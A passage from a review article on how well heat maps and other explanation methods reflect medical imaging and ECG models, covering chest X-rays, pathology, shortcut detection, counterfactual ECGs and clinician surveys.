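The second row is the most damaging. Arun and colleagues averaged the outlines from the training and validation images and used that average as the "explanation" for every new patient. It draws on neither the new X-ray nor the network, yet for pneumonia it beat seven of the eight methods. Pneumonia tends to occur in the same parts of the chest, so a map can overlap with it fairly well just by marking those parts.

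For four of the eight methods, maps from a network with random weights overlapped with the boxes marking pneumonia no worse than maps from the trained network did. For two of those four, they overlapped better.

Arun and colleagues counted a method as passing the scrambling test if its map changed at least as much as it would have between two patients. Five methods failed on the pneumothorax images and two on the pneumonia images. XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels, had the best overlap but failed on both sets, so choosing a method by overlap alone would have meant choosing one that failed the test. Grad-CAM passed on both.

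Retraining changed the heat maps. When Arun and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice on the pneumothorax images, the similarity between the two sets of maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the method. Two networks trained to outline the pneumothorax directly produced outlines with a similarity of 0.98. Every heat-map method failed at least one of the tests. The researchers recommend training a network to mark the disease if the goal is to locate it. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why a classifier reached its answer.

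Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, made the test of overlap fairer by also measuring how well radiologists agree with one another. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group outlined them again. The researchers compared seven heat-map methods with this human benchmark, using groups of 30 networks whose predictions they combined.

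Grad-CAM generally did best, but on average its overlap was 27% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower. Its overlap was 76% lower for lung lesions, but for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it agreed with the reference outlines 56% better than the second group of radiologists did. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as expected of a method that draws its maps on a coarse grid.

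The two scores could also conflict for a single image. On an X-ray showing fluid around the lung, the overlap was only 0.08, but the brightest pixel fell inside the outline, which counted as a hit.

The result for tubes, pacemakers and other devices is the hardest to interpret. The networks detected these with an AUC of 0.969, but the heat map's brightest pixel lay on a device only 36% of the time. Any piece of a tube would have counted as a hit, so a network's needing to see only a short piece does not explain the low hit rate, although it could explain poor overlap with an outline of the whole tube. The coarse map may have put its brightest point just beside a thin tube, or the networks may have relied on something else that sick patients' films have in common. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that poor localisation could come from the model or the heat map, and an overlap test cannot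 separate the two.

They also calculated these scores only for findings that the networks had correctly detected, and Grad-CAM's maps were better placed when the networks were more confident. The results therefore reveal little about cases where the network is unsure or wrong, which are the ones where a doctor most needs help.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training images so that they know what a network uses. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands, which doctors use to estimate a child's skeletal age, and with X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto every training hand X-ray from the pre-puberty group. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or blurred the background.

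They then checked that each network had learned to rely on the planted signal by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other groups and counting how often the network switched to the group associated with the signal. They classed a network as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and every group.

With both kinds of network available, they could compare maps in situations that an auditor might face. The figures below are structural similarities for the hand X-rays with the tag:

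| Method | Faulty network, tag present: similarity to a map of the tag alone | Sound network, tag present: similarity to a map of the tag alone | Tag absent: similarity between faulty and sound networks' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

An auditor who already suspects the tag and examines X-rays that carry it will see the explanations highlight it in a faulty network. They also highlight it considerably in a sound network, so she may raise a false alarm. Guided backpropagation marks the tag most clearly in the faulty network but also has the highest false-alarm score.

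The last column covers an auditor who doesn't suspect the tag and happens to look at X-rays without it. With guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps were so alike that she would have little chance of noticing anything. With the other three methods, the maps resembled each other only weakly. That difference wouldn't necessarily reveal the shortcut, because Arun and colleagues found that maps can differ this much between two networks trained in the same way. An auditor in a hospital also has no sound network for comparison. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods identified it reliably, even for someone who knew to look for it.

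Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced the result, and some saw scores for named concepts such as the planted signal. A control group saw only the predictions. Half of the participants knew there might be a shortcut.

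Among people who did not know, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds. Explanations therefore made them somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who did know, only those who saw concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2. None of this involved clinicians or medical images. A radiologist might notice an odd highlight on a chest film sooner than a layperson would on a photograph of a dog, but she might also find a reason to dismiss it.

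These results fit with DeGrave and colleagues' earlier success in finding shortcuts with heat maps, because they already suspected a shortcut and many of the cues were visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, proposes a way to score different types of explanation on the same scale and concludes that some may reveal shortcuts the user doesn't know about. The disagreement is partly about what counts as revealing a shortcut. An explanation can contain enough information for a statistical test to separate faulty networks from sound ones, but a person looking at a few examples may still miss the difference.

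### Later tests on cancer pathology

Much recent work has moved from X-rays to pathology, where a network examines a photograph of stained tissue. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, da Silva (2026) compared five heat-map methods and found that they agreed only in part. Da Silva trained three networks to recognise breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using 220,026 small image patches, and compared the maps with pathologists' annotations on 2,847 of them.

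Two of the methods were versions of LIME, which hides random parts of an image many times (10,000 in this study) and fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs. One version divided the image along visible boundaries, and the other divided it into squares. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM by weighting individual points in the network's feature maps.

| Method | Overlap with pathologists | Average drop when top pixels removed | Seconds per image |
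|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, visible boundaries | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

(The overlap figures are for the most accurate network, and the drops are averages over all three.)

Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the pathologists, but SHAP was more faithful by the removal test. A hospital that chose the map its pathologists found most convincing would have missed the most faithful one, although the difference here is small.

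The methods also marked different areas. The Dice coefficient between pairs of maps ranged from 0.52, for Grad-CAM and the square-grid version of LIME, to 0.71, for Grad-CAM++ and the other version of LIME. If two maps mark areas of equal size, a coefficient of 0.52 means that each leaves out 48% of the area the other marks. That is a lot of disagreement about a patch less than a tenth of a millimetre across, but the maps still overlapped substantially.

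The study suggests showing pathologists the areas marked by at least two of the three most similar methods. This would remove some of the quirks of individual methods. However, a pathologist could easily mistake the methods' agreement about what the network used for extra evidence of cancer.

More accurate networks produced maps closer to the pathologists' annotations, with a correlation of 0.81, and da Silva takes this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned real signs of cancer. This support is weak because the 15 combinations of network and method included only three networks. The overlap scores again covered only patches that the networks had classified correctly, and no pathologist used the maps to make a diagnosis.

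Pathologists work with whole-slide images, which can contain billions of pixels. A typical system cuts each image into thousands of patches, summarises each patch with a large pretrained network and uses a second network to combine the summaries into a diagnosis. The second network often gives each patch a weight, called attention. Developers commonly colour the slide by these weights and present the result as an explanation.

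Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, tested whether attention maps deserve this role. They compared six methods in 60 settings, made up of ten datasets, two pretrained networks and three designs for the network that combines the patches. Their removal test avoids the grey-hole problem, because these networks accept any number of patches and the researchers could simply leave some out. They removed 1% of the patches at a time, once starting with the patches that the map ranked lowest and once starting with the highest, and computed

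faithfulness = average output (lowest removed first) − average output (highest removed first)

If the output averages 0.8 in one direction and 0.3 in the other, the score is 0.5. A random map scores about zero.

Attention maps were less faithful than the three best methods in almost all settings, and fell in the same statistical group as random maps. One reason is that attention weights are never negative, so a map may colour a patch that is strong evidence *against* the diagnosis as brightly as one that supports it.

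One of the simplest methods, which gives the network one patch at a time and records the output, performed best on average. Its average rank across all settings was 1.8 out of 7 (six methods plus random maps), against 2.1 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Relevance propagation did better than the single-patch method with transformers, in which patches influence one another, presumably because a patch shown alone loses its context. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues recommend running the removal test on each new model instead of relying on one method everywhere.

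Integrated gradients, which adds up each input's effect as the image fades in from a blank one, came third in these tests. On chest X-rays, it had overlapped significantly less with the pneumothorax outlines than the average outline did. The tasks differ considerably, but poor overlap does not necessarily mean poor faithfulness. The pathology test shows only which patches mattered, because the researchers did not try to explain how the pretrained network summarised each one.

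### Tools that search for shortcuts

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, describe methods such as Grad-CAM as measuring instruments whose readings are not yet explanations. Someone has to form a hypothesis about what the readings mean and try to disprove it. Several recent tools do part of this work by analysing a whole dataset, which may reveal patterns that nobody would notice in single images.

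**Grouping explanations.** *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) extends a procedure called Reveal2Revise. It starts by computing an explanation for every image and looking for outliers, which are images or internal features for which the network seems to work unusually. In a skin cancer dataset, these might be photographs in which the network relied on a sticking plaster, since plasters appear mostly next to harmless moles.

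People look at the outliers and decide whether they share a shortcut. The software then finds a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates images with the plaster from images without it, and gives every other image a score:

shortcut score = *h* · *a*(*x*)

Here *a*(*x*) is the list of internal numbers for image *x*, *h* is the direction, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. People check the highest-scoring images and correct wrong labels, and the software recalculates the direction. It can then mark where the plaster is in each image. Developers use these labels to retrain or adjust the network so that it ignores plasters.

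Pahde and colleagues applied this method to four medical datasets, including skin photographs and chest X-rays, with both planted and naturally occurring shortcuts. The method's medical content comes from the human review. They say that developers and domain experts should ideally do this review together, but that recommendation is not evidence that clinicians have confirmed what the method found. The search for outliers can also miss a shortcut that the network uses in nearly every image, because it will not look unusual.

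A network can also use cues that no human sees, such as those that reveal a patient's sex. To find these cues, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares three networks: the one under audit, one trained to make the same diagnosis on data in which men and women have the disease equally often, and one trained to predict sex.

The tool divides every image into regions, ranks them by their brightness in each network's heat map, and takes each region's median rank across all images. The audited network and the sex-predicting network may rank regions similarly for harmless reasons, such as both using the middle of the chest. The tool therefore subtracts from both rankings whatever the balanced network's ranking can explain, then measures the correlation between what remains. A high correlation suggests that the audited network uses the same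 regions as the sex-predicting network, beyond what the diagnosis requires.

Achara and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays with and without fluid around the lung. They trained the audited network on 10,000 images, of which 4,975 showed women with fluid, 4,975 showed men without it and only 50 broke the pattern. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the type of network and how the image was divided. The correlation fell towards zero as they added more images that broke the pattern.

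They also tried to repair the networks by turning down the suspicious regions. Their measure of success was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and sex:

| Task and network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair in photographs of faces, ResNet50 | 21% | 75% |
| Blond hair in photographs of faces, InceptionV3 | 17% | 38% |
| Fluid on chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 26% | 30% |
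| Fluid on chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 35% | 33% |

The repair worked on faces but barely worked on X-rays, where the cues for sex seem to be spread over much of the image, so no small region is worth suppressing. The researchers suggest that shadows from breast tissue may explain this, but add that the networks may not work that way. They tested the method against known imbalances in the training data and did not ask radiologists to judge the maps. The method also requires someone to name the suspected attribute in advance and to have it recorded for each patient, so it can confirm a suspicion about sex but can't find a cue nobody suspected, such as a plaster.

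In the same experiments, a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the ResNet50 network's internal numbers about equally well whether the network was trained on the skewed X-rays (AUC 0.92) or on balanced data (AUC 0.91). A network can contain information about sex without using it for the diagnosis, so finding that information is not enough for an auditor to prove a shortcut.

**Separating features inside the model.** If developers know the confounder, they can try to keep it apart from the disease during training. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of doing this. Most of them split the network's internal summary of an image into two parts, *z*₁ for predicting the disease and *z*₂ for predicting the confounder, and train the network to minimise

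prediction error + *λ* × dependence between *z*₁ and *z*₂

The dependence term is large if one part contains information about the other, so training to reduce it pushes all information about the confounder out of the part used for diagnosis. Another method trains an opponent network to predict the confounder from the summary and rewards the main network when those predictions are wrong.

The medical tests used about 100,000 chest X-rays, with sex as the confounder, and about 60,000 retinal scans. Müller and Berens got the best results by combining separation with rebalancing, which makes rare combinations, such as men with fluid around the lung, appear more often during training. Using both took about as much computing time as rebalancing alone. They judged success by the networks' accuracy and the contents of the two parts, without involving clinicians. Like the previous tool, this method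 requires somebody to know the confounder in advance.

The most automated approach comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and uses a language model to label a model's internal features. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied it to chest drains, which can indicate a pneumothorax. They trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did, so the drain predicted the label perfectly.

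The classifier used summaries from a network pretrained on chest X-rays. Fel and colleagues broke these summaries into 12,288 features. At most 64 could be active in any part of an image, which makes each feature easier to name. They kept the 120 features that best separated patients with a pneumothorax from those without one. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then described what each feature responded to and scored it from 0 to 10.

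The language model scored the features under two sets of instructions. It gave 24 features a score of 8 or more when asked which ones marked a tube, drain or catheter, and 38 when asked only which ones were not real evidence of pneumothorax. The longer list included drains crossing the lung, ECG leads, the edge of the image and the word "portable" printed at the top of the film.

Next, they used the high-scoring features to rank 600 other X-rays by how strongly the suspected shortcut appeared. They compared the top and bottom of this ranking to find the directions in the network's internal numbers that corresponded to the shortcut. Finally, they retrained the classifier with a penalty when those directions affected its answer. The network could still contain information about drains, as long as the diagnosis did not depend on it.

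The ordinary classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, which is its lowest accuracy across the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain (each present or absent). A classifier trained on data in which drains were equally common in patients with and without pneumothorax reached 56.0%. With the language model's labels, several versions of the method matched or exceeded 56.0% without being given a list of the X-rays that contained a drain.

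This is impressive for a method that starts without a named shortcut, but it still relied on human labels. The researchers used drain labels to select 600 X-rays with equal numbers of patients with and without drains, and they also used labelled patients to choose the settings. A hospital facing an unknown shortcut wouldn't have those labels. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and 56% is poor accuracy for a question with two possible answers.

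Radiologists did not confirm the language model's labels in this experiment. The evidence for the labels is that accuracy improved when the classifier stopped using the labelled features. Most of the examples look right, since no radiologist would diagnose a pneumothorax from an ECG lead. But if the language model mistook a faint sign of pneumothorax for an artefact, retraining would teach the classifier to ignore that sign, and 100 test patients might include too few with it for anyone to notice.

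## Explanations in cardiology and the ECG

An ECG records small voltages on the skin as electrical signals spread through the heart. A normal beat begins with a low bump called the P wave, when the two upper chambers (the atria) activate. A tall spike called the QRS complex follows as the main pumping chambers (the ventricles) activate, and then a T wave as they recover. A standard ECG shows this from twelve angles, called leads. Cardiologists look for named features, such as a missing P wave or a wide QRS complex. Developers can train a network on ECGs labeled with the result of another test, such as an ultrasound scan showing how strongly the heart pumps. The network can then use any pattern that predicts the result, named or not, including differences too small or too scattered for a person to notice. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*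 (2023) points out that networks can tell a patient's sex from an ECG, which doctors cannot do.

The review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (2026) considers explanations particularly important for conditions that doctors don't traditionally diagnose from an ECG, such as a weak heart pump or high potassium. These explanations are also the hardest to check. An ultrasound can confirm that the heart is weak, but if a heat map highlights the end of the T wave, no cardiologist can say whether a weak heart changes that part of the ECG, because none has learned to recognize such a change. Expert opinion is therefore little help, so tests of faithfulness matter more.

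### Twelve heat-map methods on the same ECGs

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise*, tested 12 attribution methods on ECGs from the University Medical Center Utrecht. They had 873,710 recordings from 192,257 patients, with each recording reduced to one typical beat, the median beat. For each of nine findings, they trained ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting numbers. Doctors can identify all nine findings themselves, including atrial fibrillation, in which the atria quiver and the P wave disappears. The 90 networks were accurate, with an average AUC above 0.95 for every finding. Arends and colleagues then produced more than 1.5 million heat maps and ran four tests.

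**Similarity between methods.** The first comparison was between maps that different methods produced for the same network and ECG. It used a correlation that is 1 for maps of the same shape and about 0 for unrelated ones. Methods with similar mathematics often agreed, and two that compare the ECG with a reference signal had a correlation of 0.96. Methods from different mathematical families agreed poorly, and most of those related to Grad-CAM had correlations below 0.10 even with one another.

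This result doesn't show that any of the maps was wrong, because some methods measure how much the output would change if a point on the ECG moved slightly, while others measure how much that point contributed compared with a reference. Arends and colleagues therefore treat the result as a description of the methods, not a test of their faithfulness. But a cardiologist usually sees one map, and she can't tell from the colours which quantity it shows.

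**Self-consistency.** They next compared each method's maps across the ten networks trained on the same finding. Most methods had average correlations between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the ECG, was the most consistent at 0.82. Guided Grad-CAM was the least consistent at 0.29.

As with images, the maps could differ and all be faithful, but the differences would still be a problem for anyone hoping to find new signs of disease. A researcher trying to learn which parts of the ECG indicate a weak heart could get a different answer each time she retrained the network.

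**Dependence on the network's weights.** To reduce computing time, Arends and colleagues scrambled the weights of only one network, which detected atrial fibrillation. For most methods, the correlation between the new and original maps fell to nearly zero. It stayed higher for SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and plain gradient (saliency) maps, so part of what these maps show may come from the shape of the ECG.

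**Sensitivity to perturbation.** Finally, they replaced the 1% of points that a map ranked highest with values interpolated from neighbouring points, plus a little noise, and repeated this until they had replaced 30% of the ECG. Using SmoothGrad's rankings, the networks' AUC fell to about 0.50, which is no better than chance. It fell to about 0.75 with most methods, and only to 0.92 with Grad-CAM. The networks could therefore do nearly as well without the parts of the ECG that Grad-CAM ranked highest.

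Some of that difference may come from the shape of the maps. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so its highest-ranked points lie next to one another, and replacing them smooths one stretch of the beat. If SmoothGrad's points are more scattered, replacing them adds noise in many places, which could worsen a network's predictions even if the points were unimportant.

No method was clearly best across the tests. SmoothGrad did best on self-consistency and perturbation but was among the three worst when the weights were scrambled. Results from X-rays also didn't carry over to ECGs. Grad-CAM had passed Arun and colleagues' scrambling test and generally done best in Saporta and colleagues' comparison, but it was among the weakest methods on ECGs.

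Pantelidis, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues (2025), in *ECG-XPLAIM*, trained a network to detect abnormal rhythms and examined Grad-CAM maps of recordings it had classified correctly and incorrectly. They concluded that the maps showed physiologically relevant parts of the ECG. Including the network's errors is good practice, but inspecting a map can only show that it is plausible.

Arends and colleagues share Ghassemi's objection that a heat map shows only a location, so a highlighted T wave could mean that its height, shape or timing mattered. They propose six levels of explanation. Level 0 is a bare prediction, and a heat map reaches level 1. Level 2 shows how changing the ECG would change the prediction. Level 3 identifies the clinical feature, level 4 adds why that feature supports the diagnosis, and level 5 resembles an expert's full account. The levels rank how much information an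 explanation gives the doctor, not how accurately it reflects the way the model made its prediction.

They recommend treating heat maps as exploratory tools, justifying the choice of method and testing it on each new task. They prefer external validation, inherently interpretable models or counterfactual explanations, which show how an ECG would have to differ for the prediction to change. They did not test counterfactuals, so their study shows that heat maps are unreliable but not that the alternatives are better.

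In a published reply, *From signal to bedside*, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) accept the findings but note that they come from one hospital and one network design. They want researchers to report how accurate the model is, how faithful the explanation is, and how the explanation affects clinical decisions. To measure that effect, they propose randomised studies in which some doctors see only the AI's result and others also see an explanation. Researchers would compare the doctors' accuracy, whether their confidence matched it, and how often they overrode the AI's errors. They also cite a study in which clinicians rated the usefulness of ECG heat maps at 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3.

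A trial on familiar heart rhythms could show that even an unfaithful map helps doctors. A map that highlights where the P wave is missing may help a tired doctor recognise atrial fibrillation, whether or not the network used the P wave. But when the network detects a weakly pumping heart, the doctor doesn't know how to read anything in the highlighted part of the ECG. The trial would therefore not show whether explanations help with conditions that only the network can detect.

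### How cardiology studies check their explanations

Most published studies in cardiology provide much less evidence than Arends and colleagues did. Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024), in *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*, examined 213 papers found in a search up to August 2023:

| How the researchers checked the explanation | Papers | Share |
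|---|---|---|
| They didn't | 92 | 43% |
| Comparison with earlier publications | 79 | 37% |
| Computed measures, such as removal tests | 27 | 13% |
| Clinicians' judgement | 23 | 11% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because eight papers used two approaches. The review gives 11% for computed measures, but 27 of 213 is closer to 13%.)

In the 23 papers that consulted clinicians, the explanations fully matched the clinicians' expectations in 11 and partly matched them in 12. Most of these papers did not report how many experts took part, and four relied on a single expert.

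Comparing an explanation with earlier publications is a particularly weak test of it. Salih and colleagues warn that researchers may cite the findings that match their results and ignore the others. They also suggest that a condition such as heart failure has so many contributing factors that two different explanations could both match the literature. If nearly every explanation matches, the comparison cannot separate good explanations from bad ones. There may also be no literature on a sign that no doctor has seen.

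Only one paper, on congenital long QT syndrome, reported an explanation that contradicted earlier findings. In this inherited disorder, the ventricles take too long to recover. Doctors diagnose it mainly from the time between the start of the QRS complex and the end of the T wave, but Grad-CAM highlighted the QRS complex itself, which nobody had reported before. This may be a discovery, but Arends and colleagues found that the consistency of Grad-CAM's maps across retrained networks varied more than any other method's. A map from one network is therefore weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason to measure the QRS complex in more patients with the syndrome.

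Explanations of heart scans can be easier to check, because a doctor can often say where in the image the answer should be. In one study that Salih and colleagues describe, a network estimated the volume of the left ventricle from magnetic resonance images. Two cardiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, outlined the ventricle by hand, and the researchers compared the network's heat map with these outlines. As with chest X-rays, good overlap would show only that the map was plausible. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025) covers 28 studies of heart scans and chest X-rays. Most used post-hoc methods to highlight part of the image, and none used an inherently interpretable model.

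### A survey of twelve cardiologists

The results look much better when researchers ask cardiologists for their opinion. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for wearable heart monitors. It measures 40 features of each heartbeat, such as the width of the QRS complex, and classifies the beat with a set of decision trees. SHAP scores each feature's contribution to the classification, and a language model turns the scores into a short report. For one abnormal beat, the report listed a very wide QRS complex (162 milliseconds) and an inverted T wave as signs of a premature ventricular contraction, an early beat that starts in the ventricles.

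Twelve practising cardiologists read the same set of reports and rated five statements:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| The explanation of a normal beat is plausible | 11 of 12 |
| The explanation of an abnormal beat is clear | 10 of 12 |
| The report increases trust in the prediction | 11 of 12 |
| The report provides new clinical insights | 7 of 12 |
| I would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid | 9 of 12 |

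This is consistent with the results from Utrecht, because the reports name features that cardiologists already use, whereas a heat map over a raw ECG shows only a location. The survey is good evidence that these cardiologists could follow the reports and didn't find them absurd, which is useful to know before funding a larger study. Even if the twelve were a random sample of cardiologists, 11 out of 12 would be compatible with a true share from about 62% to nearly 100%.

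The survey cannot show that the reports caused the trust, because no comparison group saw the predictions alone. It also cannot show whether the trust was deserved, because Khalid and colleagues describe no reports on wrong predictions for the cardiologists to catch.

The system's most common error, at 6.4%, was confusing premature beats from the atria with premature beats from the ventricles. A premature atrial beat can also have a wide QRS complex if the signal takes an unusual route through the ventricles. A report on such an error could cite the wide QRS complex. The measurement would be true and the report faithful to the model, but it would read just like the report on a correct prediction. A harder test, and the one that matters for patients, is whether cardiologists would notice such mistakes.

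Khalid and colleagues call the survey formative and say that it is not clinical validation. Elsewhere, they say it confirms that the reports resolve the black-box problem, which is a much stronger claim than twelve opinions can support.

### Factors that a doctor can vary

Another approach is to build the prediction from parts that a doctor can see. In FactorECG, which van de Leur, Bos and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders*, one network compresses a typical beat into a short list of numbers, called factors, and a second network redraws the beat from that list. Training this kind of model, a variational auto-encoder, minimises

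redrawing error + *β* × (departure of the factors from independent bell curves)

where *β* sets the balance between the two parts. The first part makes the factors keep enough information to redraw the beat. The second pushes them to vary independently of one another, so that each is more likely to capture one kind of change.

According to the review *Quest for the ideal assessment of electrical ventricular dyssynchrony*, the developers trained FactorECG on 1.1 million ECGs and obtained 21 factors, which they then fed into conventional prediction models. A doctor can find out what a factor means by raising it while holding the other 20 constant and watching how the beat changes. If the P wave moves further from the QRS complex, she will recognise a longer PR interval, the delay between the two. The network that redraws the beat is publicly available, and it also offers a way to study conditions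 that doctors can't see on an ECG. If a model predicts a weak heart mainly from one factor, a cardiologist can at least see how that factor changes the beat.

The same review reports a test of FactorECG on 1,306 patients before they received a pacemaker that makes the two ventricles contract together. FactorECG had a c-statistic (interpreted like an AUC) of 0.69 for predicting which patients would die or need a heart transplant or a mechanical pump. The QRS area, which combines the width and height of the QRS complex, scored 0.61, and the criteria in European guidelines scored 0.57. The factors improved on what doctors already use, but this comparison doesn't show how well a black box would have done.

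FactorECG is only partly readable, because a neural network still computes the factors and people have to decide what to call them. The first version also worked only with median beats from one manufacturer's system, so *External validation of an explainable electrocardiogram-only deep learning algorithm* (2026) had to train an updated version before testing it elsewhere. The factors also aren't fixed units of the heartbeat. In a similar model that Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) describe in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, the number of informative factors ranged from 18 to 80, depending on how much information the model could store and which ECGs it was trained on.

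Patlatzoglou and colleagues also measured how much accuracy each step towards readability costs. They trained models to predict death within five years, sex and age, using ECGs from a Boston hospital and, for the factors, more than two million from Brazil:

| Model | Death (AUC) | Sex (AUC) | Age (average error, years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box network, full ten-second ECG | 0.87 | 0.94 | 7.5 |
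| Black-box network, median beat | 0.84 | 0.93 | 7.6 |
| Black-box network, median beat redrawn from factors | 0.81 | 0.90 | 8.3 |
| Black-box network, 80 factors | 0.81 | 0.91 | 8.4 |
| Linear model (a weighted sum), 80 factors | 0.76 | 0.84 | 10.0 |
| Two-way model, 80 factors | 0.72 | 0.81 | 10.8 |

The two-way model can also run in reverse to draw how a typical beat changes as age or the risk of death rises. For a higher risk of death, it drew wider QRS complexes, flatter T waves and a fading P wave, as cardiologists would expect.

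Reducing the recording to one beat lowered performance at predicting death by 0.03, probably because it discards the rhythm. Redrawing the beat lowered it by another 0.03, although the redrawn beats typically differed from the originals by only 0.006 millivolts. Replacing the black-box network with a weighted sum caused the largest loss, 0.05. These results fit Babic and colleagues' expectation that interpretable models lose real accuracy on complex signals.

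Some of the lost accuracy may not be worth keeping. Patlatzoglou and colleagues note that a redrawn beat leaves out details such as pacemaker spikes and traces of muscle activity, which a network could use as shortcuts. If the black box does use them, its advantage might shrink at another hospital. The study measured accuracy only on other patients from the Boston hospital, so the table does not show whether it would.

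### Counterfactual ECGs

A counterfactual ECG is an altered copy of the patient's recording for which the model gives a different answer. In their paper on *ExECG*, a software toolkit from a Korean company, Jang and Jo (2026) give an example from a network that detects atrial fibrillation. The network estimated the probability of atrial fibrillation at 0.0005 for the original ECG. An image-generation method adapted to ECGs produced a version that raised the estimate to 0.7712, in which the P waves had shrunk and the beats had become irregular. Both changes are textbook signs of atrial fibrillation.

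The counterfactual reveals more about the network than a heat map does. When Jang and Jo ran six attribution methods on one ECG, four highlighted the region of the P wave and two highlighted other places. Jang and Jo took the agreement of the four as a sign that the network relied on the P wave. But two of those four were saliency and SmoothGrad, which both use the same gradients, so their agreement adds little evidence. The counterfactual shows that a specific set of changes raises the probability, but it doesn't show which of them was responsible. To find out, a developer would have to shrink the P wave alone and run the network again.

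The generated ECG also contained irregular wave shapes that Jang and Jo could not attribute to atrial fibrillation. Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues write in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) that counterfactual methods often produce physiologically implausible waveforms. The generator's task is to change the model's answer, and a trace that no heart could produce may do that as well as a realistic one.

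Part of the problem is easy to check. Four of the six leads recorded from the limbs follow by arithmetic from the other two. For example, at every moment

lead III = lead II − lead I

so a generated ECG that breaks this equation is impossible. But a trace can satisfy the equation and still show a heart recovering before it has contracted, and there is no simple formula for ruling that out.

Mozolewski and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using recordings from real patients. Their method finds a typical ECG with the other diagnosis, lines up its beats with the patient's and copies across the stretches that SHAP marks as important. The classifier's output changed in 81.3% of cases overall, with a rate of 98.9% for heart attacks but only 13.2% for hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The altered ECGs differed from the originals in 78% of the signal, so a doctor would still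 have to work out which differences mattered. A beat assembled from two patients' recordings may also be one that neither heart could have produced.

How much a physiologically impossible ECG trace matters depends on who is using it. If a meaningless wiggle changes the network's diagnosis from normal to atrial fibrillation, an auditor has found a weakness in the network. A cardiologist who sees the same trace beside her patient's ECG could mistake the wiggle for a sign of disease. If the network were diagnosing a weak heart pump instead, she couldn't tell whether the altered feature was a real sign, because she doesn't know what the real sign looks like. A researcher could check by measuring that feature in thousands of real ECGs and comparing it with the patients' ultrasound scans.

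## What clinicians say they want and trust

Clinicians mostly say that a diagnostic system should explain its diagnoses. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 people, whom they call physicians although 15% were medical students. They found that 88% agreed it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, and 64% agreed strongly. Most had little experience with AI diagnosis, since 63% disagreed that they had used it, and only about four were radiologists.

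### Ratings of explanations for chest X-rays

The participants then looked at AI diagnoses of chest X-rays, with no explanation or with one of eight kinds. They rated each kind from 1 to 5 on whether it was understandable, contained enough information, would speed up diagnosis and could be used in practice. These are the average ratings for five of the nine displays:

| Explanation | Understandable | Complete | Fast | Usable |
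|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heat map | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box around the finding | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
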